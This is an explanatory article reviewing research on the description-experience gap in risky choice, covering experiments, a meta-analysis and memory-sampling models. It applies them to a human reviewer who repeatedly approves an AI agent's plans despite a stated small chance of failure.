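# The description-experience gap and how repeat approvers come to underweight rare failures

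## Learning about a risk from a description and from experience

The description-experience gap is the difference between the choices people make after reading the probabilities of outcomes and those they make after observing outcomes one at a time. It is clearest for rare events. People who read that a loss has a small probability tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn about the same loss from experience tend to choose as if it were less likely than it is. Psychologists have documented this contrast since the early 2000s, mainly with small monetary gambles. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), which compares how language models and people learn from outcomes, still lists the underweighting of rare events among the most robust findings on choice from experience.

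A repeat approver, someone who decides again and again whether proposed plans or actions may go ahead, can learn about a risk from both description and experience. For example, a person who supervises an AI agent may have read that a small share of its plans cause serious damage, and may also have approved several hundred plans without seeing any damage. She then has a stated tail risk (a small probability of a very harmful outcome, known before the decision) and a clean record (a run of approvals after which she saw no failure). Researchers have seldom tested directly whether the clean record leads her to give the stated risk less weight. Most of the evidence comes from gambles, and applying it to reviewers is an inference.

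In a decision from description, a person is told the possible outcomes and their probabilities before she chooses. In a decision from experience, she isn't told the probabilities and chooses after observing outcomes one at a time. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, illustrate the difference with the childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. A parent who looked up the side effects on the National Immunization Program's website would have read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever and about 1 in 14,000 has seizures. The doctor can read the same figures, but she has also vaccinated many children and has probably never seen one of these reactions. The parent and the doctor might disagree about the vaccine for that reason alone. Hertwig and colleagues did not test this example, but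 the doctor's position is close to that of a repeat approver, who has both the statistics and a long record of uneventful cases.

*The psychology and rationality of decisions from experience* (Hertwig, 2012) draws on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between probabilities that follow from how a thing is made, such as the one-in-six chance of each face of a fair die, and probabilities that people can only get by counting past cases. Of 116 launches of the Ariane 4 rocket, 113 succeeded, so counting gives a failure chance of about 3%. Engineers who calculate from the design of the rocket's parts may get quite a different number. A reviewer whose approvals have never led to a failure faces a similar disagreement, because counting her own cases gives a failure chance of zero.

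### Three laboratory designs

Most experiments on decisions from experience use the same simple apparatus, which Hertwig and Erev call a "computerized money machine" in *The description–experience gap in risky choice* (2009). The participant sees two buttons on a screen. Each button pays out according to probabilities she does not know, and each click produces one random outcome. The experiments differ in what a click costs and in what the participant sees after it.

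Under free sampling, she clicks the buttons as often as she likes and in any order, and the outcomes don't affect her earnings. When she feels she knows enough, she picks one button for a single draw that counts. Some experimenters instead fix the number of practice draws in advance. This design separates learning from earning, so it shows how people make a single choice after a period of observation.

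Repeated choice with partial feedback has no practice period. Every click adds to or subtracts from the participant's earnings. She sees only the outcome of the button she pressed, so she learns nothing more about a button once she stops pressing it. She therefore has to balance earning money from the button that has looked better so far against learning more about the other one.

Repeated choice with full feedback removes that difficulty. After each click, the screen also shows what the other button would have paid, so the participant learns equally about both buttons, whichever she presses.

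Hertwig and Erev report a description-experience gap in all three designs, though its causes may differ between them. Someone who samples freely may stop before seeing the rare outcome, while someone who has made a hundred choices with full feedback has normally seen a 10% event several times.

A repeat approver's situation most resembles partial feedback, because she sees what happens after the plans she approves but usually doesn't learn whether a plan she rejected would have failed. The resemblance is loose, because participants in the basic designs are given no probabilities and see the result of each click immediately, as a number. Olschewski, Luckman and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, point out that real decisions often involve delayed or non-numeric feedback, information from other people, and many more than two options. They also note that investors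 seem to like lottery-type shares with a small chance of a high return, while participants who learn from experience tend to avoid such options. Those investors also have statistical summaries and other people's stories to draw on, which may explain the difference.

### A running example

Suppose that approving a plan gains 1 unit of value, such as an hour of saved work, and rejecting it gains 0. The plan has a stated 0.5% chance of failing, and a failure loses 400 units. These numbers are invented to make the conflict between the stated risk and daily experience easy to see.

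The expected value of an option is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For approving, that is 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 400 = 0.995 − 2 = −1.005, so a reviewer who cares about average results should reject every such plan. Over 200 approvals with one failure, she would gain 199 units and lose 400, yet approving would seem worthwhile nearly the whole time.

Whether approving is the right decision depends on the size of the loss. If a failure cost 100 units, the expected value of approving would be +0.495, and approving every plan would be sensible. If a failure costs 400 units, approving breaks even when the chance of failure is 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. So a reviewer who has read that the chance of failure is 0.5%, but chooses as if it were less than half that, will approve plans that lose value on average.

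### How people weigh a probability they have read

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, is the most influential account of how people choose between gambles with stated probabilities. In the theory, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. The decision weight is how much the outcome influences the choice, and it may be larger or smaller than the probability.

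Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. On a typical trial, the computer displayed a gamble and its expected value, and the student chose between the gamble and each of seven sure amounts. A second, more closely spaced set of amounts then narrowed down where the student switched. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the median student switched at a sure loss of $14, although the expected loss is only $4. The students received a flat fee and did not play the gambles for money, but Tversky and Kahneman cite other experiments in which real payment made little difference.

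For a loss with probability p, they used this formula for the weight:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

The exponent δ controls how far the weights depart from the probabilities. If δ is 1, the denominator is 1 and the weight equals the probability. As δ falls below 1, the formula gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The median estimate of δ for losses was 0.69. The same formula with an exponent of 0.61 described the choices about gains.

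In the running example p is 0.005. Raising 0.005 to the power 0.69 gives about 0.0258, and raising 0.995 to the same power gives about 0.9965. Their sum is 1.0224. Raising the sum to the power 1/0.69, or about 1.449, gives 1.0326, and dividing 0.0258 by 1.0326 gives 0.025. A stated chance of 0.5% therefore gets a weight of about 2.5%, five times its probability.

The failure now counts as a loss of about 10 units, compared with 2 in the expected-value calculation. The formula for gains gives the 99.5% chance of gaining 1 unit a weight of about 0.94, so approving is worth roughly −9 units instead of −1.005. (Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that losses weigh a little more than twice as much as equal gains and that large amounts count for somewhat less than their face value. With both adjustments, the total is about −10.) On this model, a reviewer who relies only on the stated risk will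 reject the plan and judge it to be much worse than its expected value.

That result is an extrapolation. The smallest probability for which Tversky and Kahneman list results is 1%, and they claimed a reasonably good fit only between 5% and 95%. They warned that people may either greatly overweight a probability near zero or neglect it altogether. Some reviewers might treat "0.5%" as zero before they have approved any plans, in which case a clean record would do little to lower the weight they give it.

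### The 2004 experiment

Hertwig and colleagues compared the two kinds of decision using the same gambles. They recruited 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. The six problems came from a 2003 study by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, and each was a choice between two options. Half of the students read the outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and sampled freely before they chose. Each student faced three of the six problems, so 25 people in each group answered each problem. At the end the students played their chosen options for 2 cents a point, plus $4.50 for turning up.

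One problem offered a choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing. The gamble is slightly worse on average, at −3.2 points. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

This problem has nearly the same structure as the decision to approve a plan. The gamble leaves the student 3 points better off than the sure loss in nine draws out of ten, and 29 points worse off in the tenth. Approving a plan is likewise better than rejecting it almost every time, but occasionally far worse.

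The other problems fit the same explanation. More students chose the option with the rare outcome after sampling than after reading when that outcome was unwelcome, and fewer did when it was welcome.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Chose it after reading | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 for sure | winning nothing (20%) | 36% | 88% |
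| 10% chance of losing 32 | lose 3 for sure | losing 32 (10%) | 36% | 72% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 for sure | losing nothing (20%) | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | win 3 for sure | winning 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | winning 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

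The average difference between the groups was 36 percentage points, at the high end of what later studies found. Each cell had 25 students, so one student's choice changed a percentage by 4 points, and the difference for the 20% chance of winning 4 could easily be random variation. The other five differences were statistically significant, and all six were in the direction expected from underweighting.

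People who read probabilities tend to gamble on an unlikely gain and avoid an unlikely loss, which is how the same person can buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Hertwig describes the reverse pattern in the sampling group, where only 20% chose the 10% chance of winning 32, while 72% accepted the 10% chance of losing 32.

The experiment also helped explain why Barron and Erev had found underweighting in 2003 among people who made many choices with feedback. Either the direct experience or the repetition could have produced it. The students in 2004 made only one choice that counted per problem, and their choices still closely matched the earlier ones, with a correlation of 0.93 across the six problems. Hertwig and colleagues concluded that direct experience was responsible. Six data points are weak evidence for that, but later reports of a gap in all three designs support their conclusion.

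The study is indirect evidence about repeat approvers. The researchers counted any outcome with a probability of 20% or less as rare, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary, and their rarest outcome was five times as likely as the failure in the running example. The students took a median of 15 draws per problem across both buttons, and the largest prize was worth 64 cents. No student had both the stated probability and experience of the outcomes.

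### What underweighting means

Underweighting a rare event means choosing as if it were less likely than it is. Researchers infer decision weights from people's choices rather than asking what they believe, so a person can underweight an event without holding any false belief about it.

People's stated estimates are fairly good. Hertwig and Erev cite studies in which participants sampled outcomes and then estimated how often the rare one had occurred, and the estimates were accurate or slightly too high. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory*, asked 46 students at Ben Gurion University to sample, choose and estimate. The median correlation between the frequencies a student saw and the probabilities the student estimated was 0.97, and the typical error was 6 percentage points. An error of that size is small compared with a 50% chance but much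 larger than a 0.5% chance, so we can infer little from this result about how well people judge very rare failures.

These estimates matched what the participants had seen, which sometimes differed from the true probability. Fox and Hadar therefore distinguish three ways a rare event can lose influence. A person may, by chance, see the event less often than its probability implies, which is sampling error. She may misjudge how often she saw it. Or she may judge the frequency correctly but still give the event too little weight when she chooses. The shares in the 2004 experiment are not enough to distinguish these possibilities. A student who drew seven times from the gamble and saw seven zeros had little reason to avoid it, and her choice underweighted the rare event only relative to a probability she did not know.

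A repeat approver knows the probability of failure, at least in the sense that someone has told her. She may correctly say that it is 0.5% and still approve plans as though it were below the break-even point of 0.25%. A questionnaire about her beliefs would not detect this. An observer could infer it from her approvals, but only by also knowing how much of the 400-unit loss she expects to bear herself. A reviewer who expects someone else to bear most of it would approve the same plans even if she weighted the risk correctly.

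## Failures the reviewer has never seen

A reviewer who approves plans with a 0.5% chance of failing will often go a long time without seeing a failure. Until she sees one, the failure rate in her record is zero, even if she counts and remembers every case correctly. Nearly all researchers accept this kind of sampling error as one cause of the description-experience gap, but since 2006 they have argued over whether it is the only important one.

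### How many reviewers see no failure

Suppose 100 reviewers each approve 100 plans, and each plan independently has the 0.5% chance of failing from the running example. The probability that all 100 of a reviewer's plans succeed is 0.995 raised to the power 100, or about 0.606, so about 61 of the 100 reviewers will have seen no failure.

The binomial distribution gives the chances for the others. The probability of exactly k failures in N approvals is

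P(k) = C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here p is the chance that a single plan fails, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the N plans fail. C(100, 1) is 100, so the probability of exactly one failure in 100 approvals is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995^99, or 0.304.

| Failures in 100 approvals | Reviewers out of 100 | Failure rate in her own record | Average result per approval |
|---|---|---|---|
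| 0 | 61 | 0% | +1 |
| 1 | 30 | 1% | −3.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 2% | −7.02 |
| 3 or more | 1 | 3% or more | −11.03 or worse |

Together the reviewers approve 10,000 plans, of which 50 fail on average, so the pooled failure rate averages 0.5%, which is the true rate. No single reviewer's record can show that rate, because it would require half a failure in 100 plans, and none shows the true average result of approving, −1.005 units. For 61 reviewers every approval has turned out well, while the records of the other 39 make approving look worse than it is.

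Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, use the skewness of the binomial distribution to explain this lopsided pattern:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(N p (1 − p))

A skewness of zero means the distribution is symmetrical. A positive value means it has a long tail on the right, with many people somewhat below the average and a few far above it. Skew is greatest when events are rare and records are short. For 100 approvals with a 0.5% failure rate, the formula gives 0.99 / √0.4975, or 1.40. It gives 0.44 for 1,000 approvals at the same rate, and 0.27 for 100 observations of a 10% event.

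If one plan in 200 fails and each reviewer approves 200 plans, about 37 in 100 reviewers will see no failure, 37 will see exactly one, the expected number, and 26 will see more. More reviewers see too few failures than too many, but those who see too few are not a majority. Wulff and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the effect when they conclude that most people with a finite sample will see a rare outcome less often than its probability implies.

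A reviewer needs 139 approvals before she is more likely than not to have seen a failure, and 598 before the chance reaches 95%. These figures assume that plans fail independently. If one fault in an AI agent can cause many plans to fail in the same week, failures will tend to cluster among a few reviewers, and more of the others will have seen none. Reviewers also go longer without seeing a failure if the damage is discovered only months later or in another team's system.

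### The pooled experiments

The arithmetic above applies to reviewers as much as to gamblers, but it does not show what people do with such samples. Wulff and colleagues asked other researchers for raw data and assembled 80 data sets, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 decisions from experience. Another 31,353 decisions came from people who had read the probabilities. The people deciding from experience always sampled before making a choice that counted, and in 55 of the data sets they decided when to stop sampling.

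There are two common ways to measure the gap. The first counts how often people make the choice that underweighting rare outcomes would produce, using the 2004 experiment's 20% cut-off for rarity. The second compares each choice with the prediction of prospect theory, using Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates. Those estimates overweight rare events, so a gap appears when the theory predicts choices from description better than choices from experience. Wulff and colleagues found an average gap of 9.7 percentage points by the first measure and 13.4 by the second. The gap was in the expected direction in 21 of 33 data sets by the first measure and 29 of 35 by the second. They saw slight signs of publication bias, but correcting for it did not change the results.

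Both averages are far below the 36 points found in the 2004 experiment, and much of the difference comes from which problems the researchers chose.

People made few draws before choosing, with a median of 20 across both buttons. In 36% of trials they missed at least one possible outcome, usually the rare one. The observed frequencies matched the true probabilities exactly in only 1% of trials.

People mostly followed their own samples. When a sample contained every possible outcome, a median of 66% of choices went to the option with the better average in that sample. When an outcome was missing, the median was 89%. A reviewer with a clean record has never seen a failure, so her sample is also missing an outcome, and approving has beaten rejecting every time she tried it. Unlike the participants, who had only their samples, she also has the stated risk.

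Wulff and colleagues also found support for Hertwig and Pleskac's 2010 proposal that small samples exaggerate the difference between two options and so make the choice feel easy. The median difference between options was about 40% in people's samples, compared with 19% in the described problems. This could explain why people stop sampling so early.

Higher stakes lead people to look for longer. In a 2008 experiment by Hau and colleagues, multiplying the payments by ten raised the typical number of draws from 11 to 33. But if the risk of failure were 0.5%, about 85 people in 100 would still see no failures in 33 draws.

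### Approving as a choice between a safe and a risky option

The gap depends strongly on whether one of the two options is safe, meaning it always gives the same outcome. Wulff and colleagues separated problems with a safe option from those without one. They also analysed a smaller group of experiments with repeated choice and partial feedback. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Design | Options | First measure | Second measure |
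|---|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | one safe, one risky | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Free sampling | both risky | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Partial feedback | one safe, one risky | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Partial feedback | both risky | 7.9 | 1.1 |

The gap is about 20 points in both designs when one option is safe, but much smaller otherwise, and by some measures it almost vanishes. Only 28% of the choices in the free-sampling comparison involved a safe option, which lowered the overall average gap.

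Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options are risky, each may have a rare outcome that people see too seldom, and the two errors can cancel out. These choices are also poor at revealing a gap between description and experience, because in 40% of them someone who overweights rare events would pick the same option as someone who underweights them. The figure is 13% for choices that involve a safe option.

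Approving or rejecting a plan is usually a choice between a risky option and a safe one. In the running example, rejecting always gives 0 and only approving has a rare outcome, so no second error offsets the underweighting of that outcome. The failure is also very rare. Among choices with a safe option, the gap by the first measure was 23.5 points for the rarer events (below about 15%) and 17.1 for the more common ones. That trend is not enough to estimate the gap for a 0.5% risk, but it gives no reason to expect a smaller one.

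Rejecting is not always safe, however. A reviewer who turns down an agent's plan to update a server may then do the update by hand, with a small chance of breaking it herself. If she leaves the server alone, an attacker may exploit the old software. In those cases she is choosing between two risky options, and we would expect a much smaller gap based on the pooled data.

### What remains when people have seen the right frequencies

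If sampling error caused the whole gap, people who had observed rare outcomes as often as their probabilities imply would choose like people who had read the probabilities. Fox and Hadar came close to claiming that sampling error does explain the whole gap. They obtained the 2004 experiment's raw data and used prospect theory to predict each choice. With the true probabilities, which the sampling students never learned, the theory correctly predicted 27% of their choices. With the frequencies each student had seen, it correctly predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% for the students who had read the probabilities. For the choice between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, the share of correct predictions rose from 28% to 68%.

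In one problem, students chose between two buttons. The first gave a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points, and the second gave a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people try each button eight times, about 82 will see only zeros from the first and 10 will see only zeros from the second. About 73 will therefore see wins only from the second button. If they choose it, researchers count them as underweighting the chance of 32 points, although they don't know that chance exists.

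Fox and Hadar established that sampling error can account for most of the 2004 result. Their reanalysis is weaker evidence about how people weight a rare outcome after they have seen it. Prospect theory predicts that a student who drew only zeros from the losing gamble would choose it, but she would make the same choice if she simply preferred the button with the better average, so her choice fits both explanations equally well.

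Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) tried to remove sampling error from the experiment itself. In *Biased samples not mode of presentation*, they gave 12 pairs of gambles to 240 paid participants. Some sampled the outcomes, and others read descriptions that stated the frequencies a sampling participant had seen, a method called yoking. With yoking, the gap was only 4.8 points, and Rakow and colleagues attributed the description-experience gap to the samples rather than the way people received the information.

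Wulff and colleagues point out that yoking can make the gap look too small. Suppose a participant samples a button with a 10% chance of winning 32 and sees only zeros. Her partner then reads a description offering a choice between 0 for sure and 3 for sure. Both take the 3, but their agreement doesn't show how either would weight a rare win.

Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) changed the samples instead of the descriptions. They fixed the number of draws and sampled without replacement, so a 10% outcome came up in exactly 10% of the draws. In the larger of their two experiments, 197 people each made 80 draws and then a single choice. The gap was 18.7 points in one experiment and 22.7 in the other. Participants estimated the frequencies quite accurately, so misremembering is unlikely to explain the gap.

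Wulff and colleagues collected these and similar results:

| How researchers reduced or removed sampling error | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Higher payments, so that people sampled more | 13 |
| A large fixed number of draws | 14.8, 14.8 and 19.8 |
| A fixed number of draws, with every outcome dealt once | 18.7 and 22.7 |
| A computer that steered the draws towards the true frequencies | 26.1 and 4.1 |
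| Descriptions matched to the drawn samples | 4.8 and 10 |
| Analysis of only those trials in which the frequencies matched | 3.5 |

The weighted average is 14.8 points. The overall gap is 9.7 points, but most of these experiments used problems with a safe option, for which the gap is usually about 20 points, so 20 is the better comparison. Removing sampling error therefore seems to shrink the gap by about a quarter, not widen it. This comparison is rough because the experiments differ in other ways, and the result doesn't fit well with the conclusion of Wulff and colleagues that sampling error is the largest single cause.

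They also ran their own test on the pooled data. From 41,223 trials they selected the 3,681 in which the frequencies a person saw were within a tenth of the true values (9% to 11% for a 10% outcome, for example). A gap remained across these trials, and in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. The test avoids the side effects of yoking and of fixed samples. However, most of these people chose when to stop sampling, and those who stopped when their sample was representative may differ from those who stopped earlier or later.

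By 2014 the two sides had moved closer together. In *Beware of black swans*, de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), including Fox, Hertwig and Erev, agreed that a smaller but reliable gap remains without sampling error, but they doubted that experience itself was the reason. Fox and colleagues had found in 2013 that they could produce choices typical of experience just by rewriting a description. One version offered $150 if a twelve-sided die landed on 1 or 2, and nothing otherwise. People who read it chose as prospect theory predicts. The other version listed the faces one by one, with $150 beside the first two and $0 beside each of the other ten, and its readers showed the opposite preferences. Such a list draws attention to each outcome in proportion to how often it occurs. A reviewer's record does the same, because she meets every success separately, whereas success and failure each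 appear only once in the written description of the risk.

Another cause found in the laboratory should hardly affect a repeat approver, because she has read that plans can fail. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, attribute much of the gap to differences in what people know about which outcomes are possible and which are certain. A participant who has drawn only zeros may not suspect that a loss exists. When experimenters tell participants which outcomes are possible, the underweighting shrinks, though de Palma and colleagues note that this may not hold when people choose repeatedly with full feedback.

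### An experiment that separated four causes

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested several explanations for the gap in one experiment. They divided 198 participants at the University of Nottingham into five groups. Each gamble was a virtual deck of cards in two colours, and the colour of a randomly drawn card decided the prize. One group read the percentage of each colour. The other four turned over cards and differed in what they saw and knew.

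| Group | Cards seen | Knew that this was the whole deck | Record of the cards on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 40 | yes | yes |
| No record | 40 | yes | no |
| Unknown deck | 40 | no | yes |
| Short sample | 18 | no | yes |

Neighbouring groups differ in one respect, so each comparison isolates one possible cause. The full-information group had the same facts as the readers in a different form. Comparing it with the no-record group shows the effect of memory, and comparing it with the unknown-deck group shows the effect of doubt about the true proportions. The short sample introduced sampling error, because drawing 18 cards from a deck of 40 would miss a single rare card 55% of the time.

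Participants chose five times between each gamble and a sum of money that changed after every answer. Cubitt and colleagues' simplest test used only the first choice, in which the sum equalled the gamble's expected value, for the six gambles with a rare outcome. The readers' choices were consistent with overweighting 9.35 percentage points more often than those of the four card-drawing groups combined. This is close to the 9.7-point difference in the meta-analysis.

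Seeing the rare card too seldom was the only single cause with a statistically significant effect. The change of format, the missing record and the doubt about the deck each moved choices in the same direction, but by amounts that could be chance. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The gap between the readers and the no-record group was slightly larger than the average in the literature, but still not significant.

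Cubitt and colleagues used all five choices to estimate each person's decision weights. These weights did differ significantly between the readers and the no-record group for small chances of winning, which suggests that memory, or people's awareness that their memory is imperfect, has some effect. More surprisingly, participants who had seen the full deck generally gave rare outcomes more weight than their probabilities justified, just as the readers did. Among those who saw the rare card too seldom, the weights were mostly close to the true probabilities, as if the missing observations had cancelled an underlying tendency to overweight.

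If reviewers behave the same way, one who had seen failures at their true rate would be more cautious than the expected value requires, and the danger would come mainly from the 61 in 100 who had seen none. The experiment can't settle that, because no participant could lose money on its gambles and its rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%.

### Do people underweight rare events they have experienced?

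Like Cubitt and colleagues, other researchers have found overweighting after experience. Glöckner, Hilbig, Henninger and Fiedler (2016) reported a reversed gap, in which people who sampled gave rare events even more weight than people who read the probabilities. They described the weights with a curve whose key parameter equals 1 when there is no distortion and falls below 1 as people give rare events more weight. In the first of their new experiments, it was 0.73 for description and 0.55 for experience. Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig (2016) had 104 people answer 114 problems in both forms and obtained 0.66 for description and 0.53 for experience. Hertwig had also led the 2004 experiment that made underweighting well known.

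Most problems in these two studies had no safe option, and together the studies supplied 56% of the meta-analysis's choices between two risky options. They are strong evidence that learning from experience does not always lead people to underweight rare events. They are less relevant to a choice between approving a plan and rejecting it, because rejection is a safe option that always gives zero.

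A related objection does concern problems with a safe option. A participant who samples the safe button sees the same number every time but doesn't know that the button is safe. If the other button has produced two different outcomes, she may suspect that this one also has an outcome she hasn't seen. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, note that what looks like underweighting a real rare event may then be overweighting an imagined one. For example, a student might avoid a sure loss of 3 points because she fears that the button sometimes produces a larger loss. A reviewer normally knows what happens when she rejects a plan, so any part of the 20-point gap that arises this way would not apply to her.

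Wulff and colleagues counted 32 published analyses that estimated how people weight experienced outcomes. Twelve found underweighting of rare outcomes and 14 found overweighting. Three found overweighting that was weaker than when people read descriptions of the outcomes, one found weights roughly equal to the frequencies, and two were inconclusive. In Wulff and colleagues' own fit to the pooled data, people who chose between a safe and a risky option weighted outcomes in rough proportion to the frequencies they had seen, while people who chose between two risky options overweighted the rare ones. Wulff and colleagues advise caution about these estimates because few of the experiments used problems suited to measuring weights.

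Some of the disagreement arises because studies measure underweighting against different baselines. Early studies compared people's choices with the true probability of each outcome, while many later ones compared them with the frequency each person had seen. A reviewer who has never seen a failure and relies only on her own record gives failure a weight of zero. She shows no distortion by the later standard, because zero is the frequency she has seen, but by the earlier standard she underweights failure completely.

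Klingebiel and Zhu instead question whether the two groups in these experiments ever have equally good information. They imagine a manager who can keep an old product that earns $2 million or launch a new one. She has seen five similar launches, of which one earned $12 million and four earned nothing. The new product earns more on average if its chance of success is above 2/12, or 16.7%. Her sample suggests 20%, but five launches are too few to be sure. If she starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, Bayes' theorem gives a 26% chance that the true rate is below 16.7%. A manager who has read that the rate is exactly 20% has no such doubt. If the first manager keeps the old product more often than the second, she may be responding sensibly to weaker evidence.

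To test this, Klingebiel and Zhu added a group that read a summary of a sample, such as four draws of $0 and one of $12, without drawing it themselves. This group gave small probabilities less weight than people who read exact probabilities, and people who drew the samples themselves gave small probabilities even less weight. So the gap came partly from people having a sample instead of a probability and partly from their drawing it themselves. People with samples also chose the option with the higher expected value more often than people with exact probabilities.

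The unknown-deck group in the study by Cubitt and colleagues had a similar reason for doubt but showed no significant effect. Their record of 40 cards may have left too little uncertainty to matter, because it was much longer than the samples people usually take when they can choose when to stop.

Whether a repeat approver is underweighting the risk depends on where the stated figure came from. If 0.5% is exact, approving a plan in the running example loses value on average, however many plans have succeeded. If someone estimated the figure from a few hundred test runs, the true rate might be below the break-even point of 0.25%, and a reviewer who approves may be doubting the estimate rather than underweighting the risk.

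## Failures the reviewer has seen but gives little weight

Of 100 reviewers who each approve 100 plans, about 39 will see at least one failure. Sampling error can't explain why one of those 39 would go on approving, because failures are overrepresented in her record. Yet in experiments with repeated choice, people keep choosing an option with a rare, large loss even after suffering that loss many times. The leading explanation is that they consult only a few of their memories each time they choose. But a failure can be so memorable or painful that a person stops taking the risk.

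### Four hundred choices with feedback

Greg Barron and Ido Erev published the best-known of these experiments in 2003. Participants did not know the probabilities. They chose between the same two options 400 times with partial feedback, according to *Description- versus experience-based choice*.

Blavatskyy (2003), in *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*, reports Barron and Erev's results, averaged over all 400 choices and 48 participants. In one problem, participants chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, and they took the gamble in 60% of their choices. When Hertwig and colleagues used the same problem in 2004, only 36% of the students who read the probabilities took the gamble. A participant in Barron and Erev's experiment who gambled 60% of the time would have done so 240 times and lost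 32 points about 24 times.

The gamble loses only 0.2 points more than the sure loss on average, so choosing it was a small mistake. An average over 400 choices also can't show whether participants gambled less towards the end. But Hertwig and Erev report that rare events still have too little influence after a hundred choices with full feedback, which gives people even better information than these participants had.

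### Choosing from a few remembered cases

The small-samples model explains this behaviour with a short procedure, which a person repeats at every choice:

1. Draw k past outcomes of each option from memory at random, with each outcome available to be drawn again.
2. Average the outcomes drawn for each option.
3. Choose the option with the higher average.

In this model people forget nothing. A person may remember every loss, and estimate correctly how often losses occur, but still ignore them in most of her choices because most small samples don't contain one. Erev, in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, gives the condition for this. If an event has probability p, most samples of size k will miss it when

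k < log(0.5) / log(1 − p)

The limit is 13.5 for a 5% event, so most samples of 13 or fewer will miss it. For the 0.5% failure in the running example, the limit is 138.3.

Suppose a reviewer remembers 1,000 approvals, five of which failed, and her memory contains failures at the true rate. She draws five cases from memory before deciding on the next plan. The probability that all five are successes is 0.995^5, or 0.975. If they are, approving averages +1 and rejecting averages 0, so she approves. If one of the five is a failure, approving averages (4 − 400) / 5 = −79.2, so she rejects. She therefore approves 97.5% of the time, although approving loses 1.005 units on average.

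Drawing more cases helps only slowly. With 20 draws she approves about 90% of the time, and with 100 draws about 61%.

The size of the loss hardly affects the reviewer's decisions in this model. With 5 draws, a single loss above 4 units makes the average negative, so she approves 97.5% of the time whether the loss is 10 units or 10 million. She rejects about 1 in 40 plans when the loss is 10 units, though she should approve them all, and approves nearly all of them when it is 10 million, though she should reject every one.

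Researchers have estimated k by testing how well different versions of the model predict choices. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition at the Technion in which 14 teams tried to predict how often people would choose a safe option over a risky one. The teams could fit their models to 60 problems before predicting the results for 60 new ones. In both contests about experience, the leading models assumed that people recall about five experiences with each option. Later work on a different data set, which the next part describes, suggests that they recall 10 to 20.

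With five draws from a representative memory, the model would predict the following results for Barron and Erev's problems with a safe option:

| Safe option | Gamble | Gambling choices observed | Predicted with five draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| lose 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 60% | 59% |
| win 3 | 10% chance of winning 32 | 28% | 41% |
| win 3 | 80% chance of winning 4 | 63% | 74% |
| win 9 | 90% chance of winning 10 | 56% | 59% |
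| lose 9 | 90% chance of losing 10 | 37% | 41% |

The predictions are on the correct side of 50% every time, but two of them are more than 10 points too high.

Blavatskyy argues that we can explain the majority choices without a model of learning. People may prefer the option more likely to give the better result on a single occasion. This rule also predicts the majority choice in all five problems in the table. In another of Barron and Erev's problems, each option was equally likely to beat the other, and participants split 49% to 51%. A reviewer who followed the rule would approve every plan in the running example, because approving turns out better 99.5% of the time. But the rule doesn't explain why participants avoided the gamble with the 32-point loss in 40% of their choices. The small-samples model does, because some samples include the loss.

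### Random memories or recent ones

People might also underweight rare events because they pay most attention to what happened last. A common way to model this is to assume that a person keeps one running value for each option and updates it after every outcome:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest outcome

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest outcome. If α is 0.9, a failure in the running example lowers the value of approving from about +1 to −360. If the reviewer could see what would have happened to the plans she rejects, three successes would then raise the value to +0.64. After rejecting three plans, she would approve the fourth because the failure would by then have almost no influence on her.

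The two models differ in how a reviewer reacts to a failure. A reviewer who updates quickly becomes very cautious at first but soon forgets it. One who draws random cases from a long memory changes little, because the failure is only one of many cases she could draw.

Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, compared the models using data from 246 online workers, who chose among three buttons in two or three blocks of 100 trials, with full feedback. In one condition, a safe button always paid 0.6 points, while the riskiest button paid 1.5 points 94% of the time and lost 20 otherwise. Most participants preferred the riskiest button, although it was worth only 0.21 points on average. When the researchers fitted the updating model to each worker separately, about 32% of the workers appeared to put at least 85% of the weight on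 the latest outcome.

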